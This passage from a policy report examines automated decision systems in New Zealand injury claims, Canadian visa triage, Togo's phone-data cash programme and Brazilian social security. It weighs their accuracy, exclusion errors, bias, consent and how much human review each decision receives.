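ACC had begun with a high threshold for how confident the model had to be to accept a claim without human review. At that threshold, the software accepted 70% of non-specialist claims, and the cover teams had to handle so many of the others that they came under considerable pressure. The automated decisions seemed accurate, so ACC lowered the threshold after four weeks, and again in early 2019 to raise the share accepted to 90%. The threshold therefore depended partly on how many staff were available to review claims.

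About 60% of all claims went from the provider to a cover decision with no human step. This share is lower than the 90% because many claims needed some manual work before the software could decide on cover.

Every week, staff checked about 650 claims that the software had found acceptable. They passed any they doubted to the cover assessors, and ACC counted each one the assessors declined as a wrong acceptance. It found seven in about 37,000 checks, or 0.02%. At that rate, the 1.18 million claims would have included roughly 220 wrong acceptances. Nicholson Consulting had advised rebuilding the models if errors passed 30 in 20,000 checks, and the most so far in any 20,000 had been five.

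This is good evidence that the software rarely approved claims that staff would have refused on the same information. It can't reveal problems that would show up only in later medical notes, and it doesn't cover people whose claims the software referred to staff. The review gives no figures for how many of those people staff refused or how long they waited.

ACC's average time to approve a simple claim fell only from 14 hours to about 12.5, even though the share of claims approved within an hour rose from under 20% to 65%. If these figures describe the same claims, the slower 35% took roughly 35 hours on average. Before the change, claims that took more than an hour averaged no more than about 18 hours. This doesn't prove that difficult claims wait longer than they used to, because the slower group now contains fewer easy claims, but it is a reason for ACC to publish the waiting times of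 people it refers.

### The critics and ACC's reply

A year before the launch, researchers at the University of Otago had questioned ACC's use of another predictive tool, which estimated how long a client would use ACC's services (RNZ, 2017). They said that ACC had revealed too little about the tool and might be using its predictions to cut treatment short or, worse, to decline people who looked likely to need a lot of treatment (Otago Daily Times, *Academics query software use for risk assessment*). ACC replied that the tool was for processing claims more efficiently. The new system's restriction prevents it from declining people on the basis of such predictions, at least in the cover decision.

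Warren Forster, a Dunedin barrister and researcher, objected to the new system shortly before it started. In the Otago Daily Times article *ACC criticised for lack of transparency on new claims process*, he said ACC's data on refusals was inaccurate and disputed that claimants had consented to ACC using their old claims to build a model. James Funnell, an ACC spokesman, replied that the system was for simple and obvious injuries and could not decline anyone, and that testing had satisfied ACC that it was not biased.

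That answer didn't deal with consent, but the privacy assessment did, arguing that the rules on health information allow statistical use of records if ACC publishes nothing that could identify anyone. It also argued that ACC had no duty to tell past claimants, because it was not reasonably practicable to get the data directly from them instead of from its own records. Forster had some grounds for doubting the data, given the ten refusals that ACC's own experts thought were wrong, but errors of that kind would mainly cause the model to refer too many claims to staff.

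In 2019, Liddicoat, Gavaghan and colleagues in the Otago group noted in *The use of algorithms in the New Zealand public sector* that people could challenge an automated ACC decision in the same way as a human one. They were less sure of the legal basis for automation. A bill then before Parliament expressly authorised automated arrangements for paying court fines, with a right to review by a person. They asked why there was no such provision in other areas where agencies were already automating decisions. The legal basis for ACC's automation may never be tested in court, because people whose claims are accepted have no reason to bring a case.

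In *Government Use of Artificial Intelligence in New Zealand* (2019), Gavaghan, Knott and colleagues called for an independent regulator and warned that a promise to keep a human in the loop could become a "regulatory placebo". But Colin Gavaghan had no great objection to what ACC was doing. He told RNZ (*Govt algorithm use growing, regulation needed*, 2019) that automating simple, low-risk decisions was perhaps not a massive problem, but that decisions such as who stays in prison or keeps their children needed closer scrutiny.

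### Whether a learned model makes the decision

Ernestynne Walsh, the consultant whose talk McBeth reported, described the system as "an algorithm doing automated decision making without a human looking over the decision". This seems right for the 60% of claims that the system accepted immediately, because no official considered them before the patient had cover. ACC can revoke cover later if new information comes in.

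It is less obvious that a learned model made the decision. ACC wrote that the scores "do not determine auto-acceptance", because the rules engine makes the final decision. This describes the software correctly, but the engine's main rule is to accept a claim if its score is high enough, and that rule contains nothing about ankles or delays. If two claims each list one diagnosis and neither is of a specialist type, only their scores can lead to different results. The written rules exclude some claims from automatic acceptance, and the models' scores determine which of the others are accepted.

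ACC did not regard logistic regression as machine learning, and many people would hesitate to call it AI. Gavaghan and colleagues class regression with neural networks as a technique for building predictive models. It matters here that the model's weights came from data. ACC staff did not decide, for example, how much a 200-day delay should count against a claim for a sprained ankle.

The model estimates what ACC's own staff would have done. It has no other standard for what counts as an accident, so if staff were too generous to a certain injury for seven years, the model will repeat the error. In that sense, one could argue that officials still decide, only in advance and in bulk. But those officials decided other people's claims. None of them saw the new patient's form, so none could have noticed anything unusual about it.

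A model that learns from past decisions can also repeat any unfairness in them. In ACC's historical data, staff had accepted 97.6% of claims from Europeans and 97.0% from Māori. Such differences are minor, as ACC said, but they mean it had refused Māori claims about a quarter more often than European ones. In tests of the model, the rates were closer, at 97.7% and 97.5%, and in the first year of operation the software accepted around 90% of non-specialist claims from every ethnic group. Gavaghan and colleagues caution that leaving ethnicity out of a model doesn't guarantee fair results, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. ACC looked for such proxies and reported none.

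### Changes since the first year

During the Covid-19 lockdown of 2020, ACC raised its target for automatic acceptance from 90% to 95% because its offices had closed and it was worried about staffing. It later lowered the target to 93%, but had returned it to 95% by December 2020 "to support new ways of working". By then, about 65% of all claims involved no human step. That year's review noted an appetite for referring even fewer claims to staff, but advised against lowering the acceptance threshold any further. The remaining option was to let the complexity model pass costlier claims, which risked more expensive mistakes.

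Those seem to be the latest dated public figures. ACC's undated web page *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience*, from around the time ACC signed a government charter on algorithms, gives a figure of 92% for general cover claims. In an official information request, *Comprehensive Inquiry into the Use, Deployment, Governance, and Future Plans*, Jones (2025) asked ACC what share of its processes it automates. ACC had still not answered in May 2026.

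ACC's *Injury claim statistics* lists 45,348 decisions to decline in 2024. If the restriction still holds, people made all of those that concerned cover. ACC refuses some claims because time runs out while it is waiting for medical notes or an assessment, or because the client has stopped responding. It recorded 2,227 of these refusals among claims lodged in 2018 and 9,136 among those lodged in 2025. The number was already rising quickly before the software was introduced, so automation is not an obvious cause. Still, referral had much greater consequences for these claimants than an extra day's wait.

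The restriction also applies only to the cover decision. By 2020, ACC was using other models to sort accepted claims by how much help the patient would probably need. Most patients who scored below a threshold got no case manager unless they or their doctor contacted ACC. For people without jobs, the model estimated the chance of needing help such as home care or equipment, and in April 2021 ACC raised the threshold from 30% to 90%. A patient with an 80% chance would have got a case manager before the change, but afterwards would generally have had to ask for one. Two of these models also used gender, which ACC had excluded from the cover decision.

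Libatique reports in *ACC's use of AI for claimants draws advocate concern* that ACC has since brought in AI to help identify long-term claimants who may be ready to return to work. Forster objected again, this time saying that ACC was looking for ways to get people off the scheme rather than ways to rehabilitate them.

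## Canada: visa eligibility approved by machine, the visa by an officer

In routine visitor visa cases at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal department that issues visas, software approves the applicant's eligibility. An officer decides the rest of the application and issues or refuses the visa. ACC's software, by contrast, can accept a whole injury claim.

Canadian law requires a visa applicant to be both eligible and admissible, according to Nalbandian's *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2021), which is based on interviews with public servants. An applicant is eligible if she meets the requirements of the programme. For a visitor, the main requirement is that she will leave Canada by the end of her authorised stay. She is inadmissible if something bars her from the country, such as a criminal record, a security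 threat, a health risk or a false statement in the application.

IRCC lets software approve eligibility, which depends partly on whether the applicant will go home. When officers assess this themselves, they predict her intentions from her savings, job, family and past travel. An officer still decides admissibility, although much of that check consists of searching records. One likely reason for this division is that IRCC has many past eligibility decisions from which software can learn a pattern, whereas serious security cases are rare and missing one could do great harm.

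### How the tool sorts applications

IRCC began using the tool in 2018 for online applications from China, and soon after for those from India. Those two countries accounted for just over half of all visitor visa applications that year. According to Nalbandian, IRCC picked visitor visas because demand was rising, many cases were simple, the data were well structured, and a refused visitor has less at stake than a refused immigrant. She adds that the stakes are not low for someone trying to reach a dying relative.

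An application first goes through "officer rules" written by experienced visa officers. These pick out files that need human review, for example those with signs of criminality or those in which a child travelling alone needs a consent letter. The remaining files go to a decision tree, a machine-learning model that puts each one through a series of either-or tests until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on records released under access-to-information law, describes how the modelling software tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and kept those that were reliably associated with past approvals or refusals.

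Suppose that 2,000 past applicants had all held a Canadian visa before, had jobs and planned to stay less than a month, and that officers approved 1,990 of them. The rule describing this group would have a confidence of 99.5%. If that is above IRCC's threshold, the tool approves the eligibility of new applicants who fit the rule. This example is invented because IRCC keeps the real rules secret to prevent fraud. The department does give one example of a routine case, a person it has approved to visit Canada in the past ten years.

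The model sorts files into three tiers. In Tier 1, the tool approves eligibility without an officer's review. In Tiers 2 and 3, which hold files of medium and high complexity, an officer decides eligibility as well as admissibility. The word "complexity" is slightly misleading because the model was trained on past approvals and refusals, so a simple file can land in Tier 3 if officers tended to refuse similar people.

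The National Research Council reviewed the method in 2018 and praised it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers also recommended trying more complex models such as neural networks, but that IRCC kept the decision tree because people can follow how it reaches a result. An official involved in the project told Nalbandian that a more opaque model had performed only a little better. Nalbandian points out that the council is a federal research agency, so the government was assessing its own work.

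### The daily check, and a missing number

Every day, IRCC sends a random 10% of Tier 1 applications to officers for a full assessment. The officers don't know that the tool has approved these files. Nalbandian reports that they agreed with the tool about eligibility 99% of the time from the launch until February 2020. This is good evidence that the tool rarely approves people an officer would have found ineligible.

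How many people this affects is less clear. IRCC's announcements and briefings to Parliament give the number of applications the tool has sorted, but not the share that fell into Tier 1. Das and colleagues found that the published impact assessment also gave limited detail on how the tiers work or how they affect the way officers process a file. Without the Tier 1 share, nobody outside IRCC can tell whether automatic approval is the normal route to a visa or is limited to a minority of frequent travellers.

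### From two countries to all of them

In January 2022, IRCC updated the models for China and India and added a third for the rest of the world. IRCC (2022) announced that the tool had helped process more than a million applications and that routine files could be assessed 87% faster. IRCC specified that the 87% applied to assessing eligibility in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, a briefing for a parliamentary committee that May. An officer still has to do the other checks, so the total time to get a visa does not fall by 87%.

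IRCC also uses software to approve other kinds of application, in whole or in part. Some of this automation is older than the visitor visa tool. According to Meurrens Law, software has handled most electronic travel authorizations since 2015. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists what each tool may approve and who or what produced its rules. The table shows the main tools.

| Application | What software can approve | Source of the rules |
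|---|---|---|
| Visitor visa, from overseas | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Visitor record, for staying longer | Eligibility | Officers and machine learning |
| Permanent residence for a spouse or partner | Eligibility of both partners | Officers and machine learning |
| Work permit extension | Eligibility | Officers |
| Private sponsorship of a refugee | The sponsor's part | Officers |
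| Electronic travel authorization | The whole application | Officers |
| Emergency travel from Ukraine | The whole application | Officers |

The newest tool handles study permit extensions, which took 162 days on average when IRCC published its assessment of the tool in November 2025. Immigration News Canada reports that IRCC calls the process "partial automation" because advanced analytics approve eligibility in routine cases. By 2026, the department's automated systems had assessed more than seven million applications of all kinds, according to The Manitoban's *AI use in immigration processing*.

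IRCC therefore fully automates some decisions, but under written rules. The electronic travel authorization is a light check on people who don't need a visa and are flying to Canada. In a briefing for its incoming minister, IRCC (2025) explained that this check presumes travellers' intentions are genuine and only screens for known adverse information. As with the British passport gates, the government could automate the whole decision because it had already removed the question that calls for judgement. Where that question remains, as with visitor visas, IRCC uses a learned model to answer it in easy cases, and an officer makes the final decision on the visa.

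### The Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada has had government-wide rules for automated decision systems since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that federal departments use to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes partial automation, even when an officer makes the final decision.

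Before putting a system into use, the department must fill in an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Likely impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | None required |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible and short-term | None required |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | People must intervene at set points and make the final decision |
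| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | Same as level III |

These were the requirements in early 2024. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows that officials were revising the directive that November.

IRCC's visitor visa tool was assessed at level II, so the Directive would let software decide without direct human involvement. An officer makes the final decision because IRCC designed the process that way, and the Directive alone would not stop the department from removing that step. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a member of Parliament, lists seven published assessments, all at level II. They range from a visitor's request to stay longer to a spouse's application for permanent residence, which seems a wide range of consequences for one level.

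Level II also requires a review by at least one qualified expert. For visitor visas, IRCC published the research council's 2018 report as that review, although the report predates the Directive and was written years before the model for applications from the rest of the world. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the Directive asks about.

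Das and colleagues note that only nine of the questionnaire's 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer. They also found that IRCC rated the tool's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the tool can only make positive determinations. That rating assumes that people the tool does not approve are not harmed.

### "Officers always make the final decision"

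The first part of IRCC's public position is that its tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), which prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, repeats this and adds that the department trains officers to understand that they need not refuse a file just because the tool has not approved it. All the department's descriptions of individual tools are consistent with this position.

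The second part, that officers make every final decision, has become less accurate. In May 2022, IRCC told the parliamentary committee that officers "always" made the final decision on visitor visas. Eight months later, it published an assessment for automating simple visitor visa and work permit applications from people fleeing Ukraine. IRCC also says in its list of tools that software makes the final approval in some of those cases.

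IRCC also says in the 2026 note that it does not use "intelligent automation", which it defines as automation that uses AI to learn and make decisions. This seems inconsistent with the tools described in the same note, which approve eligibility using machine-learned rules. IRCC may mean that its systems don't keep learning while in use. Digital Watch's *Canada’s IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services* reports that IRCC considers self-adapting systems generally unsuitable for administrative decisions, because their logic can be hard to explain or reproduce.

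### The objection that sorting shapes the outcome

Immigration lawyers accept that an officer signs each refusal but argue that the sorting has already influenced it. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal IRCC figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argues that once a file is flagged as high-risk, automation bias makes officers look for reasons to refuse it. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, says that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether automated sorting played a role.

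IRCC can reasonably reply that, according to its impact assessment, officers don't know the sorting rules or receive the tool's analysis. Some of the lawyers' worry may also concern different software, such as Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that lets officers create their own "risk indicators" for applications in the queue. These indicators are not the same as tiers.

But an officer can infer, as ACC's staff can, that if IRCC asks them to assess someone's eligibility, the tool has probably not approved it. The daily check makes that inference only slightly less certain. If Tier 1 made up 40 of every 100 applications, the check would send four of them to officers along with the 60 from the other tiers, so about 94% of the files that officers assessed for eligibility would be ones the tool had not approved.

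Das and colleagues compared 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration with the official documents. In the posts, applicants tried to work out the criteria from one another's results. One described a friend who was refused a transit visa for a four-hour layover because of insufficient funds, although he had reported C$1,500 for the stop. Others were waiting for relatives to arrive for a wedding or a birth. Many asked whether their nationality or a US visa would make a difference, but the official documents contained little information about either.

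This is convincing evidence that publishing an impact assessment does not help applicants understand a refusal, but it is not evidence that sorting causes refusals. Only about 5% of the posts came from groups specifically about visitor visas, and none of those applicants could have known their tier. An overworked officer with no sorting tool might have refused the transit passenger in the same words.

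The evidence on waiting times is better. In December 2023, a witness presenting audit findings on one of IRCC's tools told a parliamentary committee that only applicants who met the tool's criteria had benefited from faster processing (openparliament.ca, 2023). IRCC had meant to use the staff time it saved on the other applications, but had not yet done so. Those applicants were not necessarily worse off than before the tool was introduced.

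### What would settle the question

IRCC has approval rates for each tier, and Meurrens Law refers to a set that runs to January 2020. Comparing these rates would not be enough to show whether the sorting influences officers. Tier 3 would probably have more refusals even if officers ignored the sorting, because the model put people there for resembling applicants whom officers had refused.

The daily check is more informative because it works as a small experiment. IRCC picks Tier 1 applicants at random and has officers treat them as though the tool had not approved them. If officers still find 99% of them eligible, losing automatic approval changes the result for only about one strong applicant in a hundred. This counts against the idea that officers refuse anyone the tool hasn't approved. The check is much less informative about borderline applicants, for whom an officer's slight suspicion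 could easily decide the outcome.

IRCC could run the same kind of experiment on the other tiers. It would pick some Tier 2 and Tier 3 applications at random, mix them with files from every tier in their usual proportions, and give them to officers who know that the pile is unsorted. The rest would go through the normal process. If officers approved, say, 70% of Tier 2 and Tier 3 applicants in the unsorted pile and 62% in the normal process, the sorting would be causing eight more refusals per hundred applicants. The experiment would also show how much longer the sorting makes people wait.

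For an easier test, IRCC could run the 2022 model for the rest of the world on applications from the year before, identify the people it would have put in Tiers 2 and 3, and see whether similar applicants were approved less often once the model was in use. But border policy was changing during the pandemic, which could also have affected approval rates.

Neither test would detect bias that the model learned from earlier officers. In a brief to Parliament, the Bellissimo Law Group objected that the technology is based on past decisions, which may reflect racism in the immigration system. IRCC could check for such bias by comparing how visitors behave after they arrive. Nalbandian reports that it already tracks adverse behaviour among people it has admitted. If Tier 2 visitors from one country obeyed the terms of their visas as reliably as Tier 1 visitors from another, that would suggest the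 model had learned the officers' prejudices along with the real risks.

New Canadian Media found no independent review of whether the sorting produces uneven outcomes. The lawyers' objection is plausible for borderline cases but remains unproven, and only IRCC has the data to test it.

### Whether the tool makes a decision

Eligibility approval in Tier 1 meets the definition of a fully automated decision, because the tool's approval takes effect without any official having considered whether that particular visitor will go home. Canadian law also seems to treat this approval as a determination, since IRCC relies on section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which allows an automated system to make "a decision or determination". The visa itself does not meet the definition, because an officer considers each case before issuing it and can refuse on admissibility grounds.

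Officers can overturn the tool's finding, but Nalbandian reports that they were told not to revisit eligibility in Tier 1 unless relevant information came up while they were checking admissibility or verifying the passport. She worries that this encourages them to accept the tool's approvals without being sure they are correct. The decision-maker of record for all these approvals was a Director General, a senior official who had approved the officer rules in advance and had no part in individual cases.

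When the tool approves a Tier 1 applicant's eligibility, a machine has therefore made that decision, but an officer still decides whether she is admissible. If she has a clean record and a valid passport, the officer has little reason to refuse her, so the tool's approval probably determines the result. For a Tier 2 applicant, the tool makes no legal decision, and the officer must decide both eligibility and admissibility.

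## Togo: cash payments allotted by a model of phone records

During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo, in West Africa, ran an emergency cash programme called Novissi, which means "solidarity" in Ewé. It used a machine-learning model to estimate how poor people were from their phone records. Unlike New Zealand's model for injury claims, which can only approve, this one also determined who got nothing. Over all its phases, the programme paid about US$34 million to more than 920,000 people, roughly a quarter of the country's adults, according to *Technology-Driven Development* (Behsudi 2022), an interview with Cina Lawson, the minister for the digital economy.

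Novissi began in April 2020 with written eligibility rules. Lockdowns had stopped many people in and around Lomé, the capital, from working, and the government wanted to pay those with informal jobs, such as street vendors and taxi drivers. It had no register of poor households, but a recent voter register listed people's homes and occupations. Applicants dialled a short code on any mobile phone and entered the details from their voter card. If they were eligible, the system automatically credited their mobile money account, held with a phone company (Debenedetti 2021, *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer*).

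Lawson told Behsudi that there was no face-to-face contact between registration and payment. Officials could still have reviewed applications at a desk, but Novissi paid about 450,000 people in its first week, which left little time for review. The first phase, whose rules were public, was therefore probably already automated.

Those rules favoured people who had lost work, not necessarily the poorest. In late 2020 the government worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, to extend Novissi to poor rural areas. There was only enough money to pay 29% of the people in those areas.

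### How the model chose recipients

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) designed the method and describe it in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. The government had decided to pay people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. To find these cantons, the researchers used a public map of estimated relative wealth for every 2.4-kilometre square in the country. The model behind the map was trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries to estimate wealth from features of satellite images that tend to go with it. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation involved in the work, gives metal roofs as an example.

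The researchers then surveyed people by phone in September 2020 and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. To measure daily consumption, they would have had to ask about more than 200 items, which is not feasible by phone, so they used a proxy means test. This test estimates a household's consumption from a few facts, such as what it owns, using weights from an earlier in-person survey. It explained about 48% of the variation in consumption across Togo, but a version built for rural areas explained only 17% of the variation there.

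Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, mobile data and mobile money. The records include the time of each call and the mast that carried it, but not what anyone said. The researchers used them to calculate around a thousand measures for each subscriber, such as how many people she called and how far she travelled. They then used gradient boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it. They trained the model on the surveyed subscribers to find which patterns of phone use went with a low proxy score, then used it to estimate every subscriber's consumption.

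Where people made their calls was often the best predictor. When the model used only location, its estimates had a correlation of 0.35 with the proxy scores, compared with 0.41 when it used all the data (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation).

People who registered in an eligible canton qualified if the model estimated their consumption at below US$1.25 a day. Novissi then paid them by mobile money for five months, at about $15.50 a month for women and $13 for men, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys to Evaluate the Impact of Cash Transfers in Togo*. Debenedetti reports that this phase had paid more than $8 million to 138,531 people by July 2021. She gives the number of cantons as 200, possibly because the programme had grown by then, while the accuracy tests cover the original 100.

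### How many of the poorest people it missed

An exclusion error occurs when a programme turns down someone it was meant to reach. Suppose 1,000 phone users live in the eligible cantons and there is money for 290 of them. A perfect method would pay the 290 poorest. In Aiken and colleagues' simulation, the model identified 47% of the poorest, so it would pay 136 of those 290 people. The other 154 would get nothing, an exclusion error of 53%, and their payments would go to 154 people who were less poor.

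The table applies the paper's results for other methods to the same 290 payments.

| Method | Payments that reach the 290 poorest | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 136 | 53% |
| Farm workers first | 119 | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 113 | 61% |
| Poorest cantons first | 96 | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 93 | 68% |
| Random choice | 87 | 70% |
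| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 64 | 78% |

The researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a method ranks people by poverty across all cut-offs. Random selection scores 0.5 and perfect selection scores 1. The phone model scored 0.70, compared with 0.64 for selecting by prefecture and 0.59 for selecting by canton.

The model did better than every other option on the list, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to identify. The mistakes were less serious than they sound, because about three-quarters of the phone users surveyed were below the international poverty line of $1.90 a day. About 87% of those the model selected were below that line, compared with the 73% that would have been expected from random selection.

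These figures come from a simulation on survey data, because the pandemic prevented the researchers from surveying people after the programme. They measure success against the proxy score, not actual consumption. In the earlier survey, which measured consumption, the model's estimates for rural households had a correlation of 0.44 with the proxy but 0.31 with consumption. The model may therefore have been worse at finding the poorest villagers than the 53% suggests.

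More poor people went without payments because they had not registered than because the model turned them down. *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021), the working-paper version of the study, follows the poorest phone users through each stage. Of 290 such people, about 175 would try to register and 138 would succeed. The model would then approve 83 and turn down 55. Most of the 152 who dropped out earlier had never tried to register, and many who did try could not get through the menus. Successful registrations took four attempts on average.

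### Whether anybody looked at individual cases

Officials could not have weighed how poor an applicant was, because they did not have the information. To protect privacy, the researchers kept the phone records and the scores, and gave the government only a list of the SIM cards whose owners qualified. Officials may have been able to add or remove a name, but they would have had no basis for doing so, and none of the published accounts mentions anyone reviewing cases.

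The accounts don't mention any way to appeal a score. The ministry hired a call centre with a free number, but Debenedetti describes it as a place to report trouble with registration or payment. A villager who called to dispute her score would have reached someone who couldn't see or recalculate it. In their working paper, Aiken and colleagues recommend that such programmes offer appeals and manual enrolment, but they don't say that Togo did.

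Some applicants may not have known that they had been turned down. In the confirmation message that Debenedetti reproduces, the programme welcomes the applicant to Novissi and says it will contact her if she is eligible. If the rural phase used the same message, applicants who were refused would have heard nothing more.

This meets the definition of a fully automated decision, and it was adverse for those above the cut-off. It is less clear whose decision it was. According to Debenedetti, GiveDirectly "financed and distributed the transfers" in this phase. University researchers ran the model. But the government decided that the money should go to the poorest people in the poorest cantons, and *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) describes the charity and the government as administering the payments together, through the state's platform. GiveDirectly says that the government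 led the programme, with support from the charity and the researchers.

This was arguably a government decision made with a charity's money. A learned model excluded people from a public programme without human review, although the budget determined how many. Responsibility was also split, because the ministry had the platform, the charity had the money and the researchers had the scores. An applicant who wanted a reason for the decision would have needed all three.

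### The emergency argument

The best defence of the model is that the alternative was no individual assessment. Togo's last census, in 2011, did not record household wealth, and sending officials door to door would have been slow and, in a pandemic, dangerous. The government had been considering paying everyone in selected areas or everyone with an informal job. Officials would not have reviewed individual cases under those plans either, and more of the poorest people would have missed out.

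This argument is convincing up to a point. It is fair to compare the model with what Togo could have done in November 2020, and Togo could not have put a careful caseworker in every canton. But the argument is a better reason for using the model than for having no appeals process. The programme ran for months, and GiveDirectly could have set aside some money for people the model had obviously misclassified.

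A rule that put farm workers first would also have come close to the model. It would have reached 119 of the 290 poorest, 17 fewer than the model, and everyone could have understood it. The government did not consider this rule, although the researchers say that it was feasible with the data available. Farm workers made up 41% of the people surveyed, so there would have been too little money for all of them, and a lottery would have had to choose among them. Some people, probably including most of the 17, would think that paying 17 more poor people is well worth using a method that nobody can explain to them.

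### Objections and replies

Many of the poorest people had no phone. In the survey of 2018–19, only 33% of women in rural areas owned one, compared with 71% of men. Aiken and colleagues argue that people without access to a phone would have missed out under any method of selection, because Novissi paid by mobile money. The model only added the requirement that a SIM card had been in use in the months before registration. But about 27% of registrations came from SIM cards with no outgoing calls or texts in that period, perhaps because people had bought a new card to apply, and the model could not score these registrations.

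The researchers also found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. They tested this on heads of household who had phones, so the finding may not hold for the rural women who had none. INCLUDE (2020), a research platform on African development, had already objected that relying on the voter register shut out refugees and migrants, but the rural phase still required people to be on it.

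Another objection is that nobody could tell what kind of phone use made someone eligible. Aiken and colleagues accept that eligibility depended on it in a complex way, but argue that complexity makes a system harder to cheat. If Novissi had simply paid whoever spent least on calls, people could have stopped calling to qualify. But the researchers also think that a one-off programme left little scope for cheating, so this is a weak reason in Togo's case. Accuracy is a better reason for using the complex model, since the simple spending rule did barely better than chance.

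People in the telephone survey agreed to let the researchers match their answers to their phone records. Applicants agreed to share their "personal information" for the purposes of Novissi, but the prompt did not mention call records. The model also estimated the consumption of other subscribers, who had not applied for anything. The researchers say they replaced phone numbers with codes, kept the data on secure university servers and gave neither the government nor GiveDirectly access to it. They suggest that future programmes could wait for a person's consent before calculating a score. Togo could probably have done this, since the model needed records only for the people in the survey and those who applied.

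### How well such models last and travel

A model of phone use goes out of date as people change their habits and numbers. When Aiken and colleagues repeated the test on a slightly different sample, using a model and phone records that were roughly 18 months old, it found 44% of the poorest people instead of 51%. An old model with current phone records found 46%, and choosing by prefecture found 43%. The model lost nearly all its advantage over choosing by prefecture when both the survey and the phone records were out of date, and current phone records alone restored only a little of it.

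Results in other countries have been mixed. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely phone models' estimates matched an index of household possessions in four countries. The correlation was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. The Afghan sample was small and came from rural households in one province, which probably explains much of the gap. Among rural people alone, the correlations in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire fell to between 0.32 and 0.37. Phone models are evidently good at distinguishing urban from rural people, but that doesn't help a programme that pays only rural people.

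Phone records also indicate lasting poverty better than sudden hardship. In the same study, the correlation with food security never exceeded 0.17. *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) examined an earlier randomised trial of Novissi. Surveys showed that the cash had improved people's food security and mental health, but estimates based on phone data did not show similar effects. This is a problem for a tool justified mainly by its use in emergencies, when aid often needs to reach people who have just lost an income.

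Phone data may work better when combined with other sources. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports that adding survey information to phone records in Afghanistan raised the AUC to 0.78. Togo is now building the records it lacked in 2020. According to allAfrica's *Togo*, a news report on the country's 2027 budget, the government's new cash programme for the poorest households is to rely on a unique identity system and a social register of households.

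## Brazil: social security claims granted and refused by computer

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) lets software grant and refuse benefits without a member of staff seeing the claim. The software granted 263,188 claims and refused 280,231 in the first half of 2025, according to *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026), a report by INSS's auditors. The claims were for six kinds of benefit, including old-age pensions, maternity pay and survivors' pensions. Unlike Togo, which had no register of poor households, Brazil has an enormous register of people's jobs and contributions, but gaps in it can leave people without benefits.

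INSS pays about 37 million people and receives more than 700,000 new claims a month, according to *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024), a study based mainly on government audits. INSS began automating decisions in September 2017, starting with old-age pensions for urban workers. *Relatório de Avaliação* (2023), an audit by CGU, the federal comptroller's office, found that nobody had formally planned the automation. It became possible to automate the whole process because INSS had started to accept data from the register instead of paper proof, and people had started to claim online.

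### How a claim moves through the system

A claimant usually applies through Meu INSS ("My INSS"), an app and website where she answers questions and can attach documents. The software looks her up in the CNIS, the national register of jobs, earnings and contributions, and in other government databases. It then adds a code to the claim for each relevant finding, such as her absence from the register of low-income families.

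INSS calls a combination of codes, answers and attachments a scenario. If a claim matches one, a tool called Workflow takes the action INSS has set for it. Workflow may pass the claim to the benefits system for a decision, ask for more documents, or refuse the claim outright. INSS also sets in advance the explanation that claimants receive in each scenario. The software checks only whether a file is attached in the right place, not what the file contains.

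For pensions, a simulator first adds up every period of work in the register and every period the applicant has added, ignoring warnings about their validity. Suppose a pension requires 15 years of contributions, the register shows 12, and the applicant adds two years from an old job. She has at most 14, so the software refuses her. This safeguard is sensible because it refuses only people who would fail even if INSS accepted everything they had entered. But CGU pointed out that INSS's own rules require it to examine any corrections people request to their records, and an immediate refusal prevents this. The safeguard also doesn't help an applicant who forgets to enter a job that is missing from the register.

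Another tool can refuse a claim for a disability or old-age assistance benefit if the claimant hasn't responded to INSS's request for documents after 35 days. It can also cancel any medical or social assessment she still has booked. Automatic refusals of disability claims for this reason rose from an average of 342 a month in early 2022 to 9,019 a month from August that year. INSS disagreed with CGU's view that this conflicted with another INSS rule, under which staff should decide such a claim on its merits or wait 75 days before closing it.

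These are fully automated decisions on whole claims, including refusals. A person who is refused can appeal, go to court or claim again after 30 days.

### Whether the system is AI

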